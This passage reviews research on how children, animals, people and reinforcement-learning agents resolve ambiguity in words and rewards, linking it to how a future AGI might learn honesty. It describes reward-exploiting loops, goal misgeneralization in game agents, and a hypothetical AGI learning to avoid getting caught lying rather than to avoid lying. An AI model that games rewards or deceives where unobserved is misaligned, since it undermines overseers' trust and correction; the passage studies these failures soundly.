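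Young children in Yurovsky and Frank's study spent more than half of the time looking at a speaker's face, but they were watching short videos and had nothing to pick up, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and Smith's. Yu and Smith's result also implies that gaze following is less important for learning words during play than many laboratory experiments suggest. But it does not show joint attention in the full sense, because neither parent nor child has to know where the other is looking.

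The clips from the Chicago families also suggest that a word is easier to guess when the parent is attending to the object it names. Among words that the children did not yet say, adults correctly guessed 40% when the parent was attending to the object, 9% when the object was visible but the parent was not attending to it, and 4% when it was out of sight.

### Cameras worn at home

Children might get unusually clear views of objects when they play with a few toys on a laboratory table, so researchers have sent head cameras home with families. Neuroscience News' *Babies' First Words Can Be Predicted Based On Visual Attention* (2016) describes recordings of 147 mealtimes with infants aged about eight to ten months. The infants' views were highly cluttered, but a few kinds of object appeared repeatedly, and these tended to be the ones whose names children learn first. An infant could become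 familiar with such objects well before learning their names.

Two larger collections cover more of daily life. SAYCam follows three children from about six months to two and a half years, with roughly two hours of head-camera video a week. BabyView is newer, with sharper video and more families. Researchers have used these recordings to train neural networks.

It is hard to check by hand whether each word matches the scene in hundreds of hours of video, so Tan and colleagues (2025) used an AI model that scores how well a sentence fits an image. They first compared its scores with human judgements. They found that close matches, such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view, were relatively rare in children's everyday experience, and much rarer than in the captioned images used to train AI. Their frequency also varied from child to child.

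The clear moments seen in the laboratory may be uncommon at home, but a rough calculation suggests that this need not matter much. If a child hears "ball" 100 times and 7% of those occasions are clear, she has seven good chances to learn it. Still, nobody knows how well such figures describe children in general. Meylan and Bergelson note that there are few long-term recordings and that most capture only a small part of what a child hears. Researchers also usually record some children and test the word knowledge of others, which makes it hard to link a particular scene to the learning of a particular word.

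### Fewer candidates to choose from

An inborn bias or an inference about the speaker helps a child choose among the possible meanings of a word. Holding a toy close to her face removes many of those possibilities before she has to choose, and so does a parent waiting to say "cup" until she is holding the cup. The child does not need to know why her view is clear, and the parent may not be trying to teach.

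But this helps mostly with mapping, and doesn't fully solve it. When a red cup fills a toddler's view, "cup" is unlikely to mean the spoon, but it could still mean the handle or the colour, so she may need something like the whole-object and taxonomic biases.

Designers could try to give an AGI similar help by issuing a reward when little else is happening that could explain it. In Byrnes's model, fewer concepts could then receive credit for the reward. This should be easier for picking up a cup than for being honest, because a lie is penalized only if somebody notices it, so lying and getting caught occur together even in a simple scene.

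## Neural networks trained to learn words

Head-camera recordings contain much of what a child sees and hears, so researchers can give them to a machine and see what it learns. They usually use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes these numbers to reduce the program's errors, and nobody has to write rules about words.

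If a network with no built-in rule about words acquires a bias from child-like input, the bias need not be innate. Children may still be born with it, since different learners can come to have the same bias in different ways. If the network fails, it lacks something that children have. This could be an inborn rule about words, but also better vision, a body or a different way of learning from errors. No network is neutral, because its design and training task always introduce biases.

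### Networks that prefer familiar answers

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested mutual exclusivity in a very simple form. They paired 100 words with 100 objects at random, one to one, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs. Then they gave each network one of the ten remaining words. The training pairs didn't show which object this word named, but a network that had learned the one-to-one pattern would put all its probability on the ten objects still without names. An untrained network would put about 10% on those ten.

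None of the more than 400 networks tested learned the pattern. Nearly all ended up putting most or all of the probability on objects that already had names, the opposite of what children do. Training on thousands of pairs did not help.

This happens because the training task pushes a network to put as much probability as possible on the right object. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to another object counts against it. The ten leftover objects are never right during training, so the network learns to give them almost no probability, whatever word it receives. A child can see the tongs, but to such a network a leftover object is only an output it has never used. The result is therefore better evidence about this training method than about whether children need an inborn rule.

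Networks can show mutual exclusivity if researchers build it in. In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) produced it by adding a constraint to the training objective, and also by having the network choose referents in a way that somewhat resembles a listener's reasoning.

### Rewarded agents and the shape bias

The shape bias appears more readily. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found it in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their finding left open whether the bias came from the networks' design or from the photographs and their labels.

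In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents to learn words from rewards. In each episode, an agent in a simulated room received one word and saw two objects. It earned +10 for bumping into the object that matched the word, −10 for bumping into the other one, and 0 if it ran out of time. At first, it also had to learn how to move and how to tell objects from walls.

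To test for a shape bias, the researchers included an invented word, such as "dax", that they always paired with a black pencil. No other training episode contained a pencil or anything black, so the rewards were equally consistent with the word meaning "black" or "pencil". The agent then had to find a dax by choosing between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its preference depended on which other words it had learned.

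| Other words in training | What the agent went by |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Colour, strongly |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | Colour |
| 20 shape words | Shape |

Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favoured colour after training on equal numbers of shape and colour words because it received colour directly in the pixels but had to work out shape from them. They attribute the shape bias found earlier in networks trained on ImageNet to the labels, since far more of ImageNet's categories depend on shape than on colour. This supports the view that children could learn the shape bias from the nouns they hear.

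The experiment is also a small example of how rewards can be ambiguous. The rewards for "dax" fit more than one meaning, and the agent's other tasks determined which one it learned. The designers could therefore change what the agent learned from an ambiguous reward without changing the reward itself. But they got a shape bias only after training the agent heavily on shape words and not at all on colour words, which would be poor training for an agent that needed both.

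Feinman and Lake (2018) found in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* that simple networks developed a shape bias from fairly few categories and examples. The bias and the networks' vocabularies grew together, as they do in toddlers.

### Learning from a child's head camera

In these experiments, the researchers chose what to pair each word with. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used 61 hours of head-camera video from the SAYCam collection, recorded by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered roughly 1% of the child's waking life over that period.

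They used contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. One part of the network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they came from different moments. If s_ij is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, the probability that the network matches frame i to its own utterance is:

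exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)

The sum runs over all utterances in the current batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a batch has three utterances. If all three are equally similar to the frame, the probability is 33%. If training raises the similarity of the correct utterance to 0.3 and leaves the others at 0.1, then with τ = 0.07 the probability is 90%. Training also matches each utterance to its frame in the same way. Over many batches, "ball" comes to resemble frames that contain balls, because little else appears so consistently with the word. This is a form of cross-situational learning.

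In a test with 22 everyday concepts, the network had to pick which of four frames matched a word, so chance was 25%. It was right 61.6% of the time. A network trained on the same material with frames and utterances shuffled scored 26.7%. The original network scored only 34.7% on a test of 64 concepts that used photographs of single objects against a white background.

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with all three SAYCam children. In a test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% on new frames from the same child's video. The lowest score was for the child whose parents often discussed things out of view.

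So a network can learn some links between words and things without a rule about whole objects or mutual exclusivity. But contrastive training presupposes a good deal:

- What people say must fit the current view better, on average, than it fits other moments.
- Someone must already have divided the speech into words, which the transcripts did.
- The network must be able to see well enough. Vong and colleagues had trained its vision on the child's video beforehand, and when they left that part untrained, accuracy fell to 38.0%.
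- The child had already chosen what to look at and hold, so the video includes the results of the child's own attention.

Contrastive training does not guarantee mutual exclusivity either. The child was usually playing with sand when his family said "hand", and the network linked both "hand" and "sand" to sand. A rule that each object has only one label would have made this mistake less likely.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much word learning depends on vision. They trained networks on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in the BabyView collection, about as many hours as a young child is awake in seven months. Some networks used a vision system already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, while others used one trained only on the children's video.

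The best network with the internet-trained vision system chose the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time. Networks with child-trained vision did far worse, though still better than chance. The internet-trained system also did better when the test used frames from children's cameras, so its advantage was not just due to the test photographs resembling internet images.

The internet images had no labels, so the vision system had not learned any names from them. But people choose what to photograph, and they often center one whole object in the picture. A system trained on such images may therefore already separate objects and group them by kind. The whole-object and taxonomic biases do much of the same for a child. Frank and colleagues conclude that good visual representations seem to be a prerequisite for learning words this way, whether children learn those representations or partly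 inherit them.

Most of the useful information came from a small part of the recordings. An automatic check classed only about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, though comparison with human ratings suggested the true figure was nearer 16%. The best network scored higher when trained on that 10% alone (88.8%) than when trained on all the utterances.

The networks also improved differently from children. One-year-olds have had more hours of experience than the networks and still know few of the test words, but they then learn them much faster. The networks may therefore lack something that develops in the second year, though this comparison can't show what it is.

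### Exclusivity with pictures and without them

Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025), in *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, found a modest exclusivity effect that nobody had programmed in. They trained networks to match recordings of spoken words to pictures of 13 kinds of thing, such as cats and umbrellas. Then they played a word the network had not learned, such as "trumpet", and showed pictures of the new thing and a familiar one. The table shows how often the networks chose the new thing, where chance is 50%.

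| Language of the test | Trained on that language only | Trained on two languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66.2% | 65.7% (with French), 63.5% (with Dutch) |
| French | 67.6% | 66.8% (with English), 69.4% (with Dutch) |
| Dutch | 67.3% | 63.5% (with English), 65.7% (with French) |

Five of the six bilingual results are lower than the monolingual ones, which resembles the weaker effect in bilingual infants. But the differences are at most four percentage points, and the standard errors are about one or two points, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

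The effect seems to come from how training arranges the network's representations of words and pictures. Training gathers each familiar word and its pictures into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart. New words and new pictures land in the space between clusters, so a new word is usually closer to a new picture than to a familiar one. Gandhi and Lake's networks had no such space because they could not represent an object they had never named.

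However, the researchers gave these networks considerable help. The parts that processed sound and images had already learned from large collections of unlabelled sounds and images, which might have included trumpets. The training pairs were also cleaner than a child's experience, because every word came with a picture of the right thing.

Training on language alone does not seem to produce the effect, at least on a small scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models to predict the next word in about four million words of speech to children. Cacioli then gave the models a sentence such as "there is a cup and a book", followed by "that is a cup" and the unfinished "this is a". If the models had learned that the second naming would refer to the other object, naming the cup should have made "book" more likely and "cup" less likely. Instead, it made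 "cup" more likely in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on model size and length of training.

The models' tendency to repeat a recently used word reflects how adults talk to children. Adults who mention a ball or a cup often mention it again within a few sentences. The tendency was weaker in the models that predicted speech best, but none of the nine combinations of model size and training reversed it.

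Cacioli also tested invented words, and the models apparently just assigned a higher probability to one invented word when it followed another. Some results looked like mutual exclusivity, but the effect was stronger when the familiar object was missing from the text, which left nothing to exclude. Cacioli argues that mutual exclusivity may require things for words to refer to, but not necessarily an innate rule. That is plausible, but no single experiment added pictures to these models while keeping everything else the same. The confusion of "hand" with "sand" also shows that having things to name isn't always enough.

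### Large models and invented objects

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, learn from far more material than any child. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them with computer-generated scenes of rooms containing toys and strange invented objects. A model had to mark the location of the "dax". The table shows the published scores converted to percentages. Each is the share of a model's choices that went to the new object rather than a familiar one, counting only scenes in which the model had recognized the familiar objects.

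| Model | One familiar object (chance 50%) | Two familiar objects (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |

Part of the drop in the last column, which Thai and colleagues describe as a sharp decline, would occur even if a model picked at random, because two of the three objects are wrong when two are familiar. CogVLM still picked the new object more often than chance in these harder scenes, while F-LMM was close to chance. Gemini's percentages mean little because it marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

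Every model did better when the question listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list shows that a dax is neither a dog nor a cat, so the models may have been able to use this contrast but often failed to draw it without the list.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, studied both mapping and extension. They made pictures of 90 things, of which 30 were familiar, 30 were combinations of familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster) and 30 were entirely new. They gave each thing an invented name, then altered the pictures step by step, for example by removing parts or changing the colour, to produce 19,176 images in all.

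When the five models had to name a picture after seeing an example, they used the invented name least often for familiar things. They tended to keep calling a chair a "chair" even after the researchers had called it a "blomwich". This resembles mutual exclusivity, though it could also be because the models had seen the usual word so many times.

The researchers tested extension by asking models and 30 adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that an altered object could share the original's name. Both were most sensitive to changes in structure, especially missing parts, and much less sensitive to changes in colour. But the models extended names too readily. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. One model even gave a 6 to about 30% of pairs of completely different objects.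 Learners with similar preferences can therefore differ greatly in how much an object must change before they stop applying a word to it.

Such models are poor evidence about what children could learn unaided. Their training text and captions come from people who already name whole objects, group them by kind and use different words for different things. A model could have absorbed these habits. Its training data may even include descriptions of the standard experiment, in which children hear an invented word, often "dax", and are expected to pick the unfamiliar object. Children also learn from people with these habits, so the problem is that the models' input comes in a quantity and form that no toddler receives.

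### Letting a word match nothing

Most of what a child hears does not name anything in view, so a network that must link every word to something will make many false links. *GAVAGAI* (Pal, Banerjee and Pani, 2026) presents a model that can leave words unlinked. It divides each video frame into 12 regions and assigns a share of each word to each region and to an extra option called NOTHING. For "oh look, are you hungry, there's the ball", it should assign "ball" to the ball and "hungry" to NOTHING.

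Let P_ij be the share of word i that goes to region j, and C_ij the cost of that match, which is low if the word and the region fit well. The model looks for the shares that minimize:

Σ P_ij C_ij − εH(P)

H(P) is larger when the shares are more spread out, so the second term discourages all-or-nothing choices. Each word's shares must add up to 1, and the total that region j receives from all the words cannot exceed a cap, b_j, except that NOTHING has no cap. The model also keeps a running tally of which words have gone with which kinds of region in earlier scenes, and lowers the cost of pairings that occur more often than chance would predict.

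The researchers trained versions of the model on 64.5 hours of SAYCam video from one child. They estimated that 74% of the content words in the video named nothing in view. The table lists each part alongside the human aid it stands in for. Accuracy is how often the model chose the correct frame out of four.

| Part of the model | Human counterpart | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NOTHING option | Realizing that a speaker isn't naming anything in view | Raised it from 28.1% to 41.5% |
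| Cap on each region | Mutual exclusivity | Raised it further, to 48.7% |
| Tally across scenes | Cross-situational learning | 48.7%, against 39.8% with raw counts |
| Filter for words that could name things | Knowledge of word types, partly from grammar | 48.7%, against 44.2% with a simple list of excluded words |
| Ready-made regions | Seeing the world as separate objects | Not tested |

The model scored 32.4% without any of this alignment, but only 28.1% when every word was forced onto a region. Too many words became attached to things that are nearly always in view, such as hands and the floor. The 61.6% that Vong and colleagues reported comes from a different test, so it is not directly comparable with these scores.

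The comparison with children is loose. A child might follow a speaker's gaze or understand the conversation, and so notice that the speaker isn't naming anything in view. The model has no speaker to watch and instead learns which words tend not to match anything in view.

The cap also resembles mutual exclusivity less than its name suggests, because it doesn't depend on whether a region already has a name. Pal and colleagues set the cap for an average region at 1.2 times the number of content words in an average scene, so it seldom has any effect there. It is much tighter for regions that appear constantly. When the researchers gave every region the same cap, accuracy was only 43.1%, little better than with no cap. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a different assumption, that people rarely name what is always there.

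### Which biases came from the data

The evidence that a bias emerged from data is strongest for the shape bias. Simple networks and rewarded agents developed it without a rule about shape, but it depended on the words in their training. Mutual exclusivity emerged only modestly, in networks that could already process sounds and images well. Standard classifiers and small language models developed the opposite tendency, and other researchers had to add a constraint, a listener-like choice rule or a cap to produce mutual exclusivity.

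The source of the whole-object bias is harder to identify, because most of these studies supplied objects in advance. Hill's agents moved among separate objects, the speech-and-image networks were tested on objects cut out from their backgrounds, and Pal's model received ready-made regions. Vong and colleagues found that their network sometimes responded to just the part of a frame that contained a ball or a car, although it was less reliable with cats and paper. This hints that some ability to pick out objects can develop from a child's own video.

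None of these experiments tested the taxonomic bias the way psychologists do, by asking whether a new word for a cow also applies to a pig or to milk. The networks did apply words to new examples of the same kind, but the incorrect options in the tests were usually unrelated things, so a network that also linked "cow" to milk could have passed.

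## Experiments on what rewards teach animals, people and AI agents

Most of the networks above learned from words paired with scenes. Rewards can be as ambiguous as words. A rat that drinks sweet water from a flashing, noisy spout and then falls ill could learn to avoid the sweetness, the flash, the noise, the spout or the room. Which of these it avoids is a question of credit assignment, and psychologists ran experiments on it long before AI researchers did.

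### Illness, shock and what rats avoid

The American psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues were studying low doses of radiation when they noticed that exposed rats drank less, but only from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber and not from the glass ones in their home cages. They suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When they sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

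Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then compared taste with light and sound. Whenever a rat licked the spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Afterwards the researchers made some rats ill with radiation or an injection and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste alone and the light and noise alone.

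| What followed the drink | Aversion to the taste | Aversion to the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Stronger | Weaker |
| Shock | Weaker | Stronger |

Which feature loses value seems to depend on what kind of bad thing happens. The rats avoided the taste after illness but the lights after a shock. Noticing tastes more than lights wouldn't explain this, because the rats should then have avoided the taste after a shock too. Nor would illness being the worse punishment, because it should then have produced more aversion to both.

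The original experiment is famous, but its evidence was weaker because it had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. A shock might make rats wary of lights and noises in general, and illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats having learned to link these cues to the shock or illness. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist, though they soon fade.

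They therefore ran a stricter test. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash or the taste of saccharin, once only. Some rats then received a shock, and others an injection that made them ill. The next day each rat received the other treatment, so that all had experienced both. Several days later, rats almost completely avoided the flash if the shock had followed it, and the saccharin if the illness had followed it. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

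Adult rats might have learned from past meals that food, not light, causes stomach trouble, so Gemberling and Domjan tested rats that were one day old. Newborn rats can't see or hear, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not the cardboard, and shock did the reverse. This is better evidence for an innate limit than anyone has for a bias in word learning, where the youngest children to show the whole-object bias were already a year old. The evidence is well controlled but comes from few researchers. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full pattern, several from his own laboratory.

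A single reward number could not produce this result by itself. If illness and shock each reached the rat's learning system only as −1, the rat would have no basis for associating illness with tastes and shock with lights. It must have some inborn link between kinds of outcome and kinds of feature. This link is coarse, because a sick rat could use it to blame what it tasted, but not to work out which of two flavours in the same meal was responsible.

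### Attention and the share of credit

Most features have no innate link to any particular reward. Standard reinforcement learning methods, which programs use to learn from rewards, become very inefficient as the number of features grows. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) proposed that the brain first narrows the problem to the features that seem relevant. Their scans of people doing such a task suggested that attention networks in the cortex do the narrowing, while the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, learn from the reward.

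Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, worked out how attention might divide the credit for a reward. Twenty-five people played a game in which they repeatedly chose among three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions affected the chance of winning points at a time. If it was tools, for example, the picture with the wrench might win points 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The rule changed every 25 choices. An eye tracker and a brain scanner recorded how much attention each player paid to faces, landmarks and tools.

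In the model that fitted best, the value V of a picture is the sum of the values v of its three features, each weighted by the share of attention φ that its dimension receives:

V = φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + φ₃v₃

After the player sees the reward r, the value of each feature i in the chosen picture changes by:

η · φᵢ · (r − V)

Here η is a learning rate. Suppose all the values start at 0, the reward is 1 and η is 0.3. If a player attends equally to all three dimensions, the reward adds 0.1 to the value of each of the face, the landmark and the wrench. If the player instead gives 80% of their attention to tools and 10% to each of the other dimensions, the same reward adds 0.24 to the wrench and 0.03 to the face, so the wrench gets eight times as much credit as the face.

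For 21 of the 25 players, this model predicted choices better than three other models that left attention out of choosing, learning or both. Activity in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that responds when rewards differ from expectations, also matched this model and none of the others. The researchers measured attention but did not control it, so they could not fully rule out that something else caused both attention and learning. Still, something similar seems to happen in rats. Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris (2018), in *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task*, trained rats on cues that combined places, smells and sights, and a model that gave each of these its own weight explained the rats' choices best.

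Attention also followed value. On 61% of choices, players attended most to the dimension that contained the most valuable feature so far. A feature that happens to gain value early therefore attracts attention, and so receives more of the credit for the next reward. This did limited harm in Leong's game, because a wrong feature soon stopped bringing rewards. An AGI that had started to attend to getting caught would receive no such correction if, in its experience, lying and getting caught always occurred together.

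### Rewards as messages

In these experiments the reward came from an apparatus. When a person hands out the reward, the learner could also ask why. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two ways to treat a biscuit from a teacher. A reward maximizer tries to get as many biscuits as possible. What they call an action-signaling learner takes the biscuit as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants. It applies Bayes' rule, much as a learner can do with words:

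P(π|h) ∝ P(π) · P(f₁|s₁,a₁,π) · P(f₂|s₂,a₂,π) · …

Here π is a behaviour the teacher might be trying to teach, h is everything that has happened so far, and each f is the feedback the teacher gave when the learner took action a in situation s.

To find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach, Ho and colleagues asked 39 adults to train virtual dogs in a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should go up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. Participants watched different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats.

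Rewarding every correct step and punishing every wrong one creates a loop that a reward maximizer can exploit. For example, a dog could take three steps along the path to the house, turn down through the flowerbeds for two steps, then step out of them and back to the start. If each correct step earns +1 and each wrong one −1, the dog gets +3 for the path, −2 for the flowerbeds and +1 for leaving them, a gain of 2 per lap. It can repeat this forever, whereas entering the house ends the game.

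The participants' own feedback on this loop added up to +1.20 on average. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one loop that was profitable by their own estimates of what a dog would like. Many did not follow the sensible pattern. Sixteen rewarded steps onto the path in either direction, so a dog could have earned treats by walking back and forth. In a further experiment, it made no difference whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only praise and scolding.

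Ho and colleagues then gave 180 people dogs that really learned from the feedback. Participants taught the action-signaling dogs the whole route. The reward maximizers learned to stay on the path but generally did not learn to enter the house, and their teachers did not reduce the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. In simulations, the reward maximizers learned the whole route when the teacher punished mistakes and saved the large reward for entering the house, but few people taught that way.

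People also seem to treat punishment as a message when they think about receiving it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

Even an action-signaling learner needs a suitable prior, and a shorter list of candidate policies helps only if it suits the way the teacher teaches. In Ho's experiment, one version of the learner considered all 2,592 policies that assign one move to each tile other than the house. Another considered only the 398 that would make sense if each tile were simply good, bad or neutral. Participants had more success teaching the first version.

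An AGI that treated its penalties as messages might be more honest. If it knew that its designers could penalize only the lies they noticed, it could conclude that they meant to discourage the lies they missed too. But Ho's learner acts on its conclusions because the researchers built it to, and an AGI might reach this conclusion without acting on it.

### How far a rule extends

Someone who learns from a penalty that a rule exists still has to decide what the rule covers, just as a child who learns a new word has to decide what else it refers to. If a farm worker scolds a visitor for opening a gate and leaving it open, the rule might only forbid people to leave open the gates they opened themselves, or it might also forbid them to walk past a gate that someone else left open. Psychologists call a rule act-based if, like the first of these, it forbids people to cause an outcome but not to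 let it happen.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that adults infer the scope of rules by the size principle, as learners do with words. An act-based rule, which forbids only causing an outcome, covers fewer cases than a rule that also forbids allowing it. If every example of a violation is something a person did, the examples would be more of a coincidence under the broader rule. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 study inferred an act-based rule after a single example in which someone caused the outcome on purpose.

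Under the size principle, though, one example is only weak evidence for the narrower rule. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it, the wider rule covers twice as many cases, so one example only doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule. Something else probably made participants so ready to choose the narrower rule. It could be an innate bias, but Ayars and Nichols suggest an overhypothesis, like the expectation that marbles in one bag share a colour. Most rules that people learn are act-based, so they come to expect the next one to be act-based too. The participants had decades of experience with rules, so their answers don't settle which explanation is right.

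People may use similar reasoning to work out whom a rule covers. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed violations of a new rule to 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. The violations all came from one of two unfamiliar groups. Partington and colleagues argue that people can infer from such samples that a rule applies only to one group, without an inborn tribal bias. It is less clear that a few examples could teach the finer parts of morality, such as when to excuse people who acted under threat or by mistake.

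The scope of the rule an AGI learns would matter a great deal. Penalties for its own lies are consistent with both "do not lie" and "keep the number of lies in the world low", and an agent with the second value would tell one lie to prevent two. People would usually assume the narrower rule. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions can't use the size principle to infer that rule, because the principle requires examples that somebody chose to illustrate the rule.

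### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. The agents are tiny by present standards, but they are still informative because the researchers controlled everything the agents experienced. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from mistakes in the reward itself. When the reward is mistaken, a learner can collect plenty of it, as Ho's circling dogs did, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized collects little.

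In their best-known test, an agent in a simple video game started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that served as its value function, and Langosco and colleagues checked what each had learned. The critic gave high scores to scenes at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's score was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times. So the critic had learned to favour the wall and the actor to favour moving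 right, although both had learned from the same coins. A brain-like AGI might not develop this split, since in Byrnes's model the value function judges the agent's plans directly.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin by training further on the new levels, without any more information about rewards.

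Other proxies were harder to remove. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on that location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In another maze, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake and went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

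The 2% remedy worked because the game still gave the right reward wherever the coin was. A penalty for lying doesn't work this way, because lies that nobody notices aren't penalized.

### Colour against shape in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test much like the one psychologists use with children. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

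In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test. The agent saw a shrunken picture of the maze, and shrinking it made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents in it. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that determined each agent's initial settings and the mazes it trained on. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

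When the researchers used a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this split to how the agents received the pictures, though the results alone might suggest that some agents had learned a colour and others a shape. The agents received each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow consists of red and green together. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

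| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent could learn to find the yellow line using either grid, and nothing in its training favoured one over the other. Given a choice between the yellow gem and the red line, an agent that relies on the green grid can't see the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If the choice is instead between the gem and a green line, the same agent can see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it then chooses the line, which makes it appear to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red grid sees only the gem in this second test.

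They checked this by having agents choose between a red line and a green one. The agents divided about evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line, and the rest is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained only a few agents would probably have missed it.

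### The maze test beside the children's test

The two tests follow nearly the same steps.

| Step | Children's shape test | Maze test |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | An adult names an unfamiliar object | The agent earns a reward each time it reaches a yellow line |
| Left open | Shape, size, texture and more | Colour or shape |
| Test | Objects that each match the first in a different way | A yellow gem and a red line |
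| Answer | The object the child chooses | The object the agent reaches first |
| Usual result | Same shape | Same colour |

Children and the maze agents differ most in how they are taught. A child may hear the name only a few times, while each agent in the simplified maze trained for ten million steps. This training made the agents skilful but did not make the goal clearer, because every reward fitted both readings of the goal. A child also comes to the test already able to see separate objects and knowing other nouns, which mostly group objects by shape. The maze agents had to learn to see from the rewards, and had no other goals to suggest what this one might be. Hill's word-learning agents came to prefer shape after training on other shape words, so the maze agents' preference for colour may reflect their narrow training more than a general tendency in machines.

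In both tests the learner has to choose between the options offered, and can also reach one of them by accident. Cimpian and Markman let children answer that nothing matched. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents stepped on an invisible object on the way to the goal about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a complete preference. They also recorded the length of each route, because trained agents usually needed about four steps and random ones 96, so a long route showed that an agent was lost and had not chosen.

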